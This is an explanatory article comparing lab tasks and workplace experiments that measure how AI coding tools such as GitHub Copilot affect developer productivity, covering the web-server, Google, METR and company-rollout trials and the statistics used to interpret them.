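# AI coding productivity in lab tasks and in workplace experiments

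## What do lab tasks and workplace experiments each measure?

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete or edit software code. Since 2022, researchers have run randomized experiments to measure how these tools affect developers' productivity, and the best-known results conflict. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), freelancers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a small web-server task in 55.8% less time than freelancers without it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers at three companies who took up Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (bundles of code changes) a week. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, found that experienced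 developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI.

Two of these percentages are changes in time, and the third is a change in a count. They also concern different people, different work and, in METR's case, newer tools. Some of the disagreement may therefore be real, and some may come only from what the researchers chose to measure. Telling these apart requires terms from both experimental economics and software work.

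### Random assignment

A developer cannot do the same job for the first time both with AI and without it. *Field Experiments in Economics* (Levitt and List, 2008) treats this as the basic difficulty in measuring any causal effect. The remedy is a control group of similar people who do not get the treatment. The paper's example is Louis Pasteur's public test of his anthrax vaccine, in which 25 vaccinated and 25 unvaccinated sheep all received a lethal dose of anthrax, and all the vaccinated sheep survived while the rest died.

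Coding tools have much smaller effects than that, so it matters more whether the two groups were alike at the start. If developers choose whether to use AI, the keen ones, or those with easy work that week, may end up in the AI group. The comparison then has a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks measured differ from those that matter. Assigning the tool at random, as with a coin flip, removes this problem because it leaves only chance differences between the groups, and those tend to shrink as the groups grow.

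Chance errors never vanish entirely, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effects that are statistically compatible with the data. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises output by 20%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 4% to about 36%. Over many repeated experiments, intervals built this way would contain the true effect about 95% of the time. Two trials with estimates that look far apart can easily have overlapping intervals.

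### Commits, builds and pull requests

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. They often work from issues, which describe bugs to fix or features to add. As they work, they save small steps as commits and occasionally run a build, which turns the code into a working program and shows whether it compiles. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a bundle of code changes submitted for review and merging. A colleague reads it and may ask for changes before the code becomes part of the project.

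Researchers often count a pull request as one completed task, but the size of these tasks varies by employer. Before the experiments, developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, compared with 0.13 at the consultancy Accenture. Cui and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the extra checks Accenture needs before it changes a client's live code. Comparisons across companies therefore use percentage changes, since raw counts would make Microsoft's developers look six times as productive as Accenture's.

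The tools also differ. Code completion suggests the next lines while a person types. For example, when a developer begins a function called "add_two_numbers", it might suggest returning the sum of the two inputs. Copilot worked this way in 2022 and 2023. A coding agent plans, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. METR's participants mostly used Cursor, a code editor that offers both. Completion mainly saves time on typing and looking things up. Developers who use an agent spend more of their time writing instructions, waiting and checking its output, so there is no strong reason to expect the same effect from both.

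### From the lab task to the natural workplace experiment

In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) restates a taxonomy that he and the economist Glenn Harrison published in 2004. It sorts experiments by who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know they are being studied.

| Design | Participants | Environment | Aware of the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whoever is convenient, usually students | Built by the researcher | Yes |
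| Artefactual field experiment | People from the trade in question | Built by the researcher | Yes |
| Framed field experiment | People from the trade in question | Their natural one | Yes |
| Natural field experiment | People from the trade in question | Their natural one | No |

The web-server trial is strictly an artefactual field experiment, since working programmers did an assignment that the researchers had written, but Becker and colleagues group it with lab experiments. "Lab task" describes its central feature well, because every participant did the same well-specified assignment once while researchers timed it.

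A workplace experiment is a randomized comparison of people doing their ordinary work over weeks or months. METR's trial was a framed field experiment, because the developers worked on real issues but knew about the study and typically recorded their screens. The company trials come closest to natural field experiments, because the companies ran them in the ordinary course of business and Microsoft sent its control group no message about the study. They don't fit the category perfectly, since Microsoft's treatment group got an email presenting Copilot as a productivity tool and Accenture asked managers to encourage its use, so these people at least knew that their employer took an interest.

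List also writes down what each step away from the natural setting can do to an estimate. Call the average effect in the population and environment under study, with nobody watching and nobody volunteering, $\tau^{\circ}$. A laboratory estimate then differs from it by four terms:

$$\tau^{lab} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

$\Delta_S$ is the error from studying the wrong people, $\Delta_E$ the error from an artificial environment, and $\Delta_A$ the change in behaviour when people know someone is watching. $\Delta_P$ comes from participation, because people who expect to gain from a treatment, or who have time to spare, are more likely to sign up. An artefactual experiment removes $\Delta_S$, a framed one also removes $\Delta_E$, and a natural one removes all four. List concludes that economists should read results from different designs as estimates of different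 things, rather than as competing measurements of the same thing. For example, Copilot could more than halve the time it takes to write a web server but save far less time in an ordinary week's work, and both estimates could be correct.

The taxonomy says little about several features that matter in software:

- the participants' experience, both in general and with this particular code;
- the task, which may be a tidy exercise or a vague bug report;
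- the codebase, which may be nearly empty or a million lines long;
- the duration, from an hour or two to most of a year;
- what the researchers randomize: people, teams or tasks;
- what they count.

These six factors can vary independently. For example, a study could time experts on a standard exercise inside a huge codebase, or count novices' pull requests for a month. When two published trials differ on all six, calling one a lab study and the other a workplace study does not explain any difference in their results.

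The experiments also differ in what they randomize. Randomizing people, as in the web-server trial, means comparing different programmers, who vary enormously in speed. Randomizing whole teams limits the spread of the tool to coworkers in the control group, but it leaves fewer independent units and so widens the confidence interval. Microsoft randomized some developers individually and others by team. The third company, an electronics manufacturer that the paper doesn't name, used a staggered rollout, in which every team gets the tool but on a randomly assigned date. METR randomized tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. This design needs far fewer people because each developer is compared with himself or herself, but it is vulnerable to spillover, since something a developer learns from AI on one task may help with a later task done without it.

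### Time, throughput and value

Time on task is the minutes or hours a person needs to finish a given piece of work. Throughput is the number of tasks finished in a fixed period, such as pull requests a week. Converting one into the other is simple arithmetic, though the result often surprises people. If a task takes $T$ hours without AI and AI cuts that by a fraction $r$, it now takes $(1-r)T$ hours. The speed ratio is time without AI divided by time with AI:

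$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{T}{(1-r)T} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

A hypothetical developer who has 30 hours a week for tasks of 3 hours each finishes 10. If AI halves the time per task, she finishes 20, so 50% less time means 100% more output. A 20% cut in time gives an output ratio of 1.25, and a 75% cut gives 4. If AI slows her down, $r$ is negative. Tasks that take 25% longer give a ratio of 0.8, or 8 tasks a week. The phrase "50% faster" is ambiguous because it can mean half the time or one and a half times the output. Becker and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of this problem in their own wording, since they use "speedup" and "slowdown", which describe rates, for a percentage change in time.

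The conversion holds only if hours and task size stay fixed. If the same developer halves her time per task but then codes for only 20 hours, she finishes about 13 tasks instead of 20. If she keeps her 30 hours but splits each job into two pull requests, the count rises to 40 with no extra work. Becker and colleagues object to studies that count output because AI can lead people to write wordier code or break work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply, in effect, that company norms keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable. That seems plausible for a few months of code completion, but it is an assumption. Randomizing who gets the tool does not remove this risk, because any splitting it caused would happen mostly among the people who have it. METR avoided the problem by having developers define their tasks before randomization.

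The average percentage of time saved per task can differ from the percentage saved in total. If AI halves the time for a 1-hour task and doesn't change the time for a 9-hour task, the average saving per task is 25%, but total time falls by only 5%, from 10 hours to 9.5. Becker and colleagues define their effect as a ratio of average times, which corresponds to the 5% figure.

Neither measure captures value gain, which is how much more useful a person's work becomes with AI. Suppose a developer used to finish 10 tasks a week, each worth one unit to her employer, and now finishes 15 with AI. If the 5 extra tasks are worth a fifth of a unit each, her throughput rises 50% but the value of her work rises only 10%. AI can also make work more valuable without saving any time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI coding, classes merged pull requests per engineer as a measure of output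 volume rather than of productivity in the strict sense. None of the three headline trials measured value gain directly.

### Being offered a tool and using it

Many people who are offered a new tool don't use it. Suppose a company offers one to 100 developers, 40 use it, and the average output of all 100 rises 4% compared with a control group without access. The 4% is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not people use it. This is the access effect, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect.

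The adopter effect is the estimated effect on those who took up the tool because they were offered it, or in economists' terms the local average treatment effect. If the 60 non-users gained nothing, the whole rise must come from the 40 users, and (if they started from average output) their own output must have risen by 4% / 0.40 = 10%. In general:

$$\text{adopter effect} = \frac{\text{access effect}}{\text{share using it in the offered group} - \text{share using it in the control group}}$$

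If 10% of the control group had used the tool anyway, the divisor would be 0.30 and the adopter effect about 13%. Dividing increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimate, so a standard error of 2 points on the access effect becomes 5 points when the divisor is 0.40. The calculation also assumes that the offer has an effect only through use of the tool. If the company bundles the offer with a course that helps everybody, the adopter effect will wrongly include the benefit of the course.

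Which effect matters depends on the decision. A manager who plans to offer licences and let her staff decide whether to use them wants the access effect. Someone who expects nearly everyone to adopt soon may prefer the adopter effect, though adopters are not a random sample. Cui and colleagues note that this could bias the estimate in either direction, because the people who respond to an invitation may be those with the most to gain or less active developers who write little code.

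The 26% from the company trials measures the effect of AI on developers who adopted it. METR's 19% is closer to the effect of having access to AI, since developers could choose not to use it on tasks where it was allowed. The distinction hardly matters in the web-server trial, because 40 of the 45 people in the Copilot group had the tool running and accepted suggestions from it.

### Precision and realism

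List names four conditions that an experiment must meet to give a trustworthy estimate for the people it studies: assignment is random, one person's assignment does not affect another person's results, everyone gets the treatment they were assigned, and the researchers observe everyone's outcome. According to List, a laboratory can enforce all four, while a natural field experiment guarantees only random assignment. The other three are harder to meet in workplaces, where colleagues share code and tips and employees resign partway through. At Microsoft, developers in the control group asked for Copilot, and the comparison ended earlier than planned. Online lab tasks do not fully meet the conditions either, because a freelancer working from home can quit.

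Lab tasks allow precise timing of identical work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, software recorded when each participant opened the assignment and when their code first passed all twelve tests. Everyone did the same task, so differences between tasks could not affect the result. Weekly counts at a company are much noisier. At Microsoft, developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.49, and in most weeks a given developer completed none. This variation can leave a study with a wide confidence interval even when it follows thousands of developers.

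Workplace experiments are more realistic than lab tasks. The code has a history, reviewers enforce standards, and developers decide when to use the tool. The experiments also include meetings, interruptions, and work that researchers wouldn't think to put in an exercise. A natural experiment also doesn't rely on volunteers.

A workplace experiment measures the effect only for the population and setting it covers. In List's example, a retailer runs an experiment on its customers in Atlanta in 2026, and a policymaker who cares about Phoenix in 2030 needs a further argument to apply the result there. The company trials of Copilot tested a completion tool from 2022 and 2023 with those firms' developers. Applying their result to coding agents, or to a different kind of employer, also requires a further argument.

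## What did the single-task experiments find?

In the best-known lab experiment, the web-server trial, AI cut the average time professional programmers took to complete a single task by 55.8%. Google later based its own experiment on the same assignment, also with professional programmers, and found a reduction of only about 21%. Some smaller lab experiments have shown no clear time saving.

### The web-server trial

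Sida Peng of Microsoft Research ran the trial with two researchers from GitHub and one from MIT, and they reported it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Microsoft owns GitHub, so three of the four authors worked for the company that sells Copilot. The trial lasted from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available.

The researchers advertised for experienced JavaScript engineers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In the posting, they named Copilot, mentioned that people would work with or without it, and gave a maximum expected time of about an hour. They made 166 offers, and 95 freelancers accepted. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. The participants who finished had six years of coding experience on average and a median income between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. Most were between 25 and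 34 years old and lived in India or Pakistan.

A web server receives requests from browsers in a format called HTTP and sends back pages. The participants wrote a simplified version in JavaScript that only had to read a request as a string of text and return the right response as another string. For example, it had to return the error code 404 if the requested file didn't exist, and 405 if the request used any method other than GET, the command for fetching a page. Participants started from a skeleton codebase. They could read but not change the twelve tests their code had to pass, and each time they uploaded their work they could see how many it passed. Developers rarely get such a complete specification at work, or such a clear signal that they are done.

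Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Copilot group also watched a one-minute video about the tool. Participants earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, $80 for taking between 61 and 90 minutes, and only $20 for taking more than 150. The control group knew from the posting that other people might have an AI tool, which may have discouraged some of them, but the pay for speed still gave them a strong reason to hurry.

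Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71.17 minutes on average and the control group took 160.89, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so its true size is very uncertain. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If Copilot had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.0017 (the p-value).

Some of the time saving comes from four very slow finishers, all in the control group, who each took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results hold without these four. The published averages imply that the other 31 finishers in the control group averaged at most about 143 minutes, so excluding the four would reduce the saving to about 50% or less.

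Afterwards the researchers asked the Copilot group how much the tool had helped. They also showed the control group a one-minute video demonstration and asked how much Copilot would have helped them. Both groups guessed 35% on average, well below the measured effect. The matching averages suggest that using Copilot for an hour or so taught people little about how much time it saved.

The paper also reports that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot. The evidence is thin, because the p-value for years of experience was 0.063, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the researchers examined eight characteristics in a small sample. Five people in the Copilot group hadn't finished signing up for the tool, which probably makes the estimate of Copilot's effect slightly too low. The researchers used twelve tests to check that the server responded as specified, but they didn't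 measure code quality, such as whether the code was secure or easy for someone else to change.

### Timing only the people who finished

A more serious weakness is that the two averages leave out everyone who did not finish. Only 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it completed the task and the survey. Random assignment made the original groups alike, apart from chance, but the two groups of 35 may differ systematically because Copilot may have affected who finished.

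Comparing average times only among people who finish can mislead. Suppose each group contains four programmers who would need 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours, and AI makes no difference to their speed. If everyone finishes, both groups average 3 hours. If the slowest person in the control group gives up, that group's average falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to make people take 50% longer. If the slowest person in the AI group gives up instead, AI seems to cut the time by a third.

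It is hard to know whether the web-server trial's estimate of 55.8% is too high or too low. Slow workers had more reason to quit, because their pay shrank with every half hour. If most of the missing people were slow, the control group probably lost more of its slow workers than the Copilot group did, which would make the estimate too low. But some people with Copilot may have quit because it gave them bad suggestions, and leaving them out would make the estimate too high. The share of people who finished was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, with an interval from 11 points lower to 25 points higher, so the trial can't establish whether Copilot helped people finish.

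Researchers can fix this fairly simply by treating everyone who didn't finish as slower than everyone who did, then comparing the medians of the full groups. The median of 50 people lies between the 25th and 26th fastest, and 35 people in the control group finished, so the missing times wouldn't affect the median. This still assumes that the people who quit would have been slow, but it keeps them in the comparison.

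The result of an earlier, smaller experiment depends on which participants are counted. For *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman recruited 24 people, nearly all of them students at two research universities. Each participant did two of three Python tasks, one with Copilot and one with IntelliSense, a conventional tool that lists possible next words. The researchers randomized the order of both the tasks and the tools. The easiest task was to delete two columns from a data file, the middle one was to collect the links from a web page, and the hardest was to draw a chart. Participants had 20 minutes for each task and could search the web.

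Participants averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). These averages leave out people who ran out of time, which happened five times with Copilot and twice without. In three of the five Copilot failures, the tool first produced incorrect code, which participants then spent a long time trying to debug. The paper also prints the individual times. If unfinished attempts and the few that ran slightly over 20 minutes are all counted as 20 minutes, the averages become 11 minutes 31 seconds with Copilot and 11 minutes 28 seconds without, so Copilot no longer has an advantage.

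Although the study was small, its results still limit how large the time saving could plausibly be. Based on the p-value, the finishers' times are compatible with a saving of up to roughly 45%, which is below the web-server result. Yet 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, often because it gave them a starting point and spared them a web search, so people can evidently like a coding tool for reasons that don't show up in their completion times.

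### Google's version of the task

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 full-time Google software engineers on a coding task. The researchers started from the web-server task and looked for something closer to their colleagues' daily work. Participants had to write a service that logs messages from a fictional product to Google's internal file storage. They began with ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to update the build, data-structure and test files as well as write new code. They were done when all the tests passed. The researchers tried the task on eight engineers beforehand and expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

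The AI group used three features of Google's internal code editor:

- code completion;
- Smart Paste, which adjusts pasted code to fit its new surroundings;
- Natural Language to Code, which drafts an edit from a written instruction.

All three were already available to every engineer at the company, so the control group had to switch them off. To take part, engineers needed at least a year at Google, proficiency in C++ and some experience with this type of work. Everyone received training on the AI features before random assignment put 48 people in each group. In the web-server trial, by contrast, people were introduced to Copilot through a short video. At Google, some engineers in the control group may have been working without tools they used every week.

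Among the 93 engineers who finished, those with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a difference of 18 minutes, or about 16%. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 6 minutes slower with AI to about 42 minutes faster.

The researchers didn't base their estimate on these raw means. They took the logarithm of each person's time, which is common with data of this kind, because a handful of very slow people can dominate an ordinary average. A difference in average log time also converts easily to a percentage. If the difference is $\beta$, AI changes the time by a factor of $e^{\beta}$, so the percentage saved is

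$$100 \times (1 - e^{\beta})$$

A simple comparison of log times showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The paper's text gives the average log time as 4.6 with AI and 4.3 without, which would mean that AI made people slower. These two numbers appear to be swapped, since the raw means and every regression in the paper indicate that AI made people faster.

Paradis and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and how much they usually code. In the best-fitting model, $\beta$ was −0.24, which gives the headline figure of 21% less time. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, and the p-value rises to 0.086, so the adjusted estimate is no longer significant at the usual level.

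Most of this change seems to come from a chance imbalance between the groups. In the AI group, 44% of engineers said they coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. These heavy coders took about 32% less time, whichever group they were in, so the AI group would probably have been a bit faster even without AI. Multiplying the imbalance of 16 percentage points by the heavy coders' advantage of 0.38 in log time gives 0.06. This equals the difference between the estimate of −0.30 (a 26% saving) in a model without these personal characteristics and the estimate of −0.24 (a 21% saving) in the preferred model. The 21% is therefore the better estimate, even though its p-value is higher.

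Only three people failed to complete the task, so unfinished tasks are hardly a problem here, unlike in the web-server trial. But the regressions use all 96 recorded times, and the shortest is 4.4 minutes, on a task that the researchers expected to take at least half an hour. Because its group has fewer than 50 people, that one time lowers the group's average log time by about 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect.

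Google's trial was a lab task in a real environment, though people often list it among the company rollouts because it used the company's own engineers, editor and codebase. Paradis and colleagues invented the product, booked time in the engineers' calendars and gave everyone the same assignment, designed to take no more than three hours. The data included none of the engineers' ordinary work. The researchers call their experiment a lab study and note that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution. They also acknowledge a risk of bias from evaluating their own company's tools.

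### Why did Google find a smaller saving?

The two trials have the same basic design, but almost everything else about them changed.

| | Web-server trial | Google trial |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 2022 | Summer 2024 |
| Participants | 95 freelancers, mostly in India and Pakistan | 96 full-time Google engineers |
| Assignment | Toy web server in JavaScript | Logging service in C++ |
| Starting code | A skeleton with twelve tests | Ten files and 474 lines in Google's codebase |
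| AI tools | Copilot | Three internal features |
| What the clock counted | All time from opening the assignment to passing the tests | Time in the editor and related coding tools |
| Average time with and without AI | 71 and 161 minutes | 96 and 114 minutes |
| Estimated saving (95% interval) | 55.8% (21% to 89%) | 21% after adjustment (40% less time to 3% more) |

The intervals overlap between 21% and 40%, so chance could explain part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

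Paradis and colleagues say Google's tools may differ from Copilot in important ways, but they think the difference in results is more likely due mostly to the participants. The freelancers probably varied far more in skill than Google's engineers, and a tool that suggests working code should be most useful to people who would otherwise struggle to write it.

This is plausible, but the evidence from within the trials doesn't support it much. In the web-server trial, less experienced people seemed to gain more, though the p-value was weak, as already mentioned. At Google, senior engineers gained slightly more from AI than junior ones, but the p-value was 0.706, which is no evidence either way. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024), a user study that recorded people's screens as they coded, found that the benefit varied with the task and the person's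 experience, and that AI could even make experienced participants slower. Perhaps the difference in experience between a struggling freelancer and a Google engineer matters a great deal, while differences among Google engineers matter very little. Google's trial couldn't detect the larger difference because it included no novices.

The difference in tasks could explain the gap between the web-server and Google results at least as well as the difference in participants. Codex, the model behind Copilot in 2022, was trained on code from 54 million public repositories, many of which must contain simple web servers. Google's task required knowledge of the company's internal storage and conventions, so suggestions of a few lines could help only in part. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved algorithmic exercises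 in Python, finishing 42.3% faster with Copilot. Although these participants were not freelancers from an online marketplace, their time saving was closer to the web-server result than to Google's, perhaps because the exercises were also short and self-contained. Borg and colleagues caution that the bank's paper omits some details of its methods, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The age of the tools seems less likely to explain the difference, because Google's features were two years newer and newer models should, if anything, have saved more time. How each trial measured time could also matter. The web-server times included breaks, while Google's measure was designed to count only coding activity. Breaks would add noise to the web-server results and would distort the estimate if one group took more of them.

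The two trials differ in at least five ways, so the data can't show which difference caused the gap. Giving Google's engineers the original web-server task would directly test the company's preferred explanation. If they saved about 55% of their time, the participants couldn't be the main reason for the gap, and if they saved about 20%, the assignment would look much less important. Giving freelancers a task inside a large existing codebase would also help, though Google probably couldn't use its own code for this.

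For now there is little reason to treat 55.8% as the normal effect of AI on a short task. *Vibe Coding* found that this is the most repeated productivity number in the literature it reviewed, but every later extension to a broader population has produced a smaller one. This isn't very surprising, because small trials produce erratic estimates and a first result tends to become famous when it happens to be large.

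### Lab tasks with chatbots and agents

By 2025 researchers could test assistants that write an entire solution on request. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did not find larger savings with such an assistant than those reported for code completion. They recruited 52 people through an online platform and randomly gave half of them a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had 35 minutes for two small exercises with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. The assistant had access to their code and could produce a full, correct answer to both exercises.

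The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without (p = 0.391). This gap slightly understates the benefit of AI, because four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the control group 67%.

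The assistant could solve both exercises at once, but it saved so little time because many participants didn't ask it to. Screen recordings showed that some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions, and up to six minutes on a single question. Four people had the assistant write everything and pasted in the result, and they averaged 19.5 minutes. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code and averaged 31 minutes. Participants chose these approaches themselves, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them. Still, people who want to understand the code will save less time than the tool could save them.

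In a pilot of the same experiment with 20 participants, AI saved a statistically significant amount of time (p = 0.03), and 90% of the AI group finished within 35 minutes, compared with 60% of the control group. Recordings showed that people without AI kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with the library. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure learning rather than recall of syntax, so they added syntax hints to the instructions. In the main study, the time saving was no longer significant. Both samples were small and chance may explain some of the change, but the hints probably reduced AI's advantage by giving everyone help with syntax that only the AI group had in the pilot.

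The pilots also showed that control groups in online experiments may use AI despite being assigned to work without it. On the first platform the researchers tried, 35% of the no-AI group used AI, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. If AI saves time, this cheating makes the measured benefit too small. It probably mattered less in the web-server trial, which ended months before ChatGPT appeared. For any later trial with unsupervised participants, it is worth asking how the researchers knew that the control group wasn't using AI.

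The difficulty of the task can also affect how much time AI saves. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with and without AI both averaged about 4 minutes on the first exercise. On the third and hardest, the group without AI averaged 11.4 minutes and the AI group 5.9. The researchers ran no statistical test on these times. In the 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, harder tasks produced more failures with Copilot, so AI doesn't always help more on harder tasks. The benefit presumably depends on whether the tool can solve the task.

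These times don't include later work on the code. Borg and colleagues studied that work in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who used AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, but the researchers didn't assign the groups at random. They put people in the AI group if they already used AI and liked working with it, so selection may have affected the result. The second phase was randomized. Different developers received code from one group or the other and extended it without AI. They took about as long with either kind, and the quality of their code didn't differ significantly. For a task of this size, the first developer's use of AI didn't seem to make the code harder to extend.

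People who use AI to write code may understand that code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either a coding agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. There was no group without AI, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did substantially worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to the game using only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent were no faster than the others and lost most of their advantage in accuracy, even though they had started from better code.

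## What did the rollouts at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company find?

Three companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers and counted the work developers completed over weeks or months. Cui and colleagues analysed the data in a paper accepted by *Management Science*. Their main estimate is that developers who adopted Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

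At Microsoft and Accenture, developers who were offered Copilot produced only about 5% more than those who weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. The 26% figure is an estimate that corrects for the many people who didn't use the tool, not a gap observed between two groups of developers. How far to trust it depends mostly on that correction.

### Three trials with different designs

Mert Demirer, one of the paper's authors, stressed that the companies designed and ran the trials and that the researchers only analysed the data, Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The companies wanted to decide whether to buy or expand Copilot, and each adapted its trial to its own constraints.

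| | Microsoft | Accenture | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022–April 2023 | July–December 2023 | September–October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Unit of randomization | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
| How developers heard about Copilot | Email | Email, training and managers' encouragement | Invitation only |
| Comparison | Invited or not | Invited or not | Invited earlier or later |
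| Developer-weeks with no pull request | 63% | 87% | 66% |

Microsoft's developers worked mostly in the United States. The company randomized 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 in teams of about six. Accenture ran its trial in Southeast Asian offices, inviting 61% of the participants and offering them a voluntary online training session. The third company, the electronics manufacturer, introduced the tool to 432 teams in six weekly waves, so the first teams had it up to six weeks before the last.

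### Why thousands of developers weren't enough

At all three companies, most developer-weeks had no pull requests, but one developer at Microsoft had 892 in one week, presumably with the help of a script. With data this uneven, comparing Microsoft's two groups in a single week would give a standard error of about 9% of average output.

Low adoption makes this worse. If 40% of the invited group use Copilot and each becomes 20% more productive, the whole group's output rises by only 8%, which is less than one standard error for an estimate from a single week of data. Adding more weeks helps, but less than adding the same number of observations from new developers would, because a person who writes many pull requests in one month tends to write many in the next.

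At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. The company sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, and adoption reached 42.5% within two weeks. Soon afterwards, Microsoft granted the control group's requests for access. The trial nominally lasted about seven months, but the two groups differed greatly in their use of Copilot for only about six weeks.

Training and encouragement raised adoption faster at Accenture, where it levelled off at just over 60% within two months. But the company had only a few hundred participants, who averaged about one pull request every eight weeks. The third company had by far the most developers, but it invited everyone within six weeks, so there was little time when only some teams had the tool.

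### From the offer to the adopter effect

Developers chose whether to use Copilot, so Cui and colleagues use random assignment as an instrument instead of simply comparing users with non-users. An instrument is something that changes whether people use the tool but has no other connection to how much they produce. In its simplest form, the method divides the access effect by the difference in adoption between the two groups, as described earlier.

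For the first 29 weeks of Microsoft's rollout, before the control group got access, Cui and colleagues estimate an access effect of 3.91% and an adopter effect of 22.19%. Dividing the access effect by the adopter effect gives 0.18, so the offer raised adoption by about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks. By the end of the period, 44.2% of the invited developers had adopted Copilot, but the average is much lower because most of these adopters started late.

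The standard errors, 3.83 points for the access effect and 22.02 points for the adopter effect, are about as large as the estimates. At Accenture, the access effect was larger (9.41%), but the adopter effect was smaller (18.65%) because the offer raised adoption by about 50 points.

For their main estimates, the researchers do the same thing with a regression that follows each developer from week to week:

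$$y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \mu_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ completes in week $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 0 until the developer first uses Copilot and 1 from then on. $\mu_i$ accounts for lasting differences in output between developers, $\gamma_t$ accounts for weeks when everybody produces less, such as Christmas, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. The researchers estimate the adopter effect, $\beta$, using only the part of $D_{it}$ that random assignment predicts, which leaves out differences due to personal enthusiasm. A developer who tried Copilot once and gave up still counts as an adopter, so $\beta$ is the effect of taking up the tool rather than of using it every week.

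The calculation assumes that the offer affects output only through use of Copilot. This seems safe at Microsoft, where the offer was just an email, but less certain at Accenture, where managers encouraged the invited developers to adopt the tool. Developers who know their managers are interested in a productivity experiment may work harder, and the estimate of Copilot's effect would include the result of that extra effort.

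The method also assumes no spillover between colleagues. At Microsoft, a colleague must approve every pull request. If Copilot users submit more of them, teammates in the control group may spend more time reviewing and less time writing their own code, which would make the measured effect too large. Spillover could also make it too small, for example if control developers reuse code written with Copilot. The risk is greatest at Accenture and in the part of Microsoft's trial that randomized individuals.

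OpenAI released ChatGPT three months into Microsoft's trial and well before the other two began. Some developers in the control groups may have used it for coding. If so, the trials measure what Copilot adds to other AI help rather than the effect of having AI at all.

### Why some weeks count for more

Dividing by an adoption difference of 5 points multiplies the random error in the access effect by 20, while dividing by 40 points multiplies it by only 2.5. Weeks with a large difference therefore give much more precise estimates, and Cui and colleagues weight each week by its adoption difference.

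Let $a_t$ be the access effect in week $t$ and $p_t$ the difference in adoption. In a simplified version of the method, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum_t p_t a_t}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

and the unweighted estimate is the sum of the $a_t$ divided by the sum of the $p_t$. Suppose a trial has eight weeks with an adoption difference of 10 points, followed by two weeks with a difference of 50. The last two weeks determine 56% of the unweighted estimate and 86% of the weighted one. If every week is equally noisy and the noise is independent from week to week, weighting cuts the standard error by about a quarter.

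Weighting also lets the researchers use data from after the control group got access, since adoption still differed somewhat between the groups. In January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's original treatment group had adopted Copilot, compared with 64.0% of its control group. Without weights, months with such a small difference would add mostly noise.

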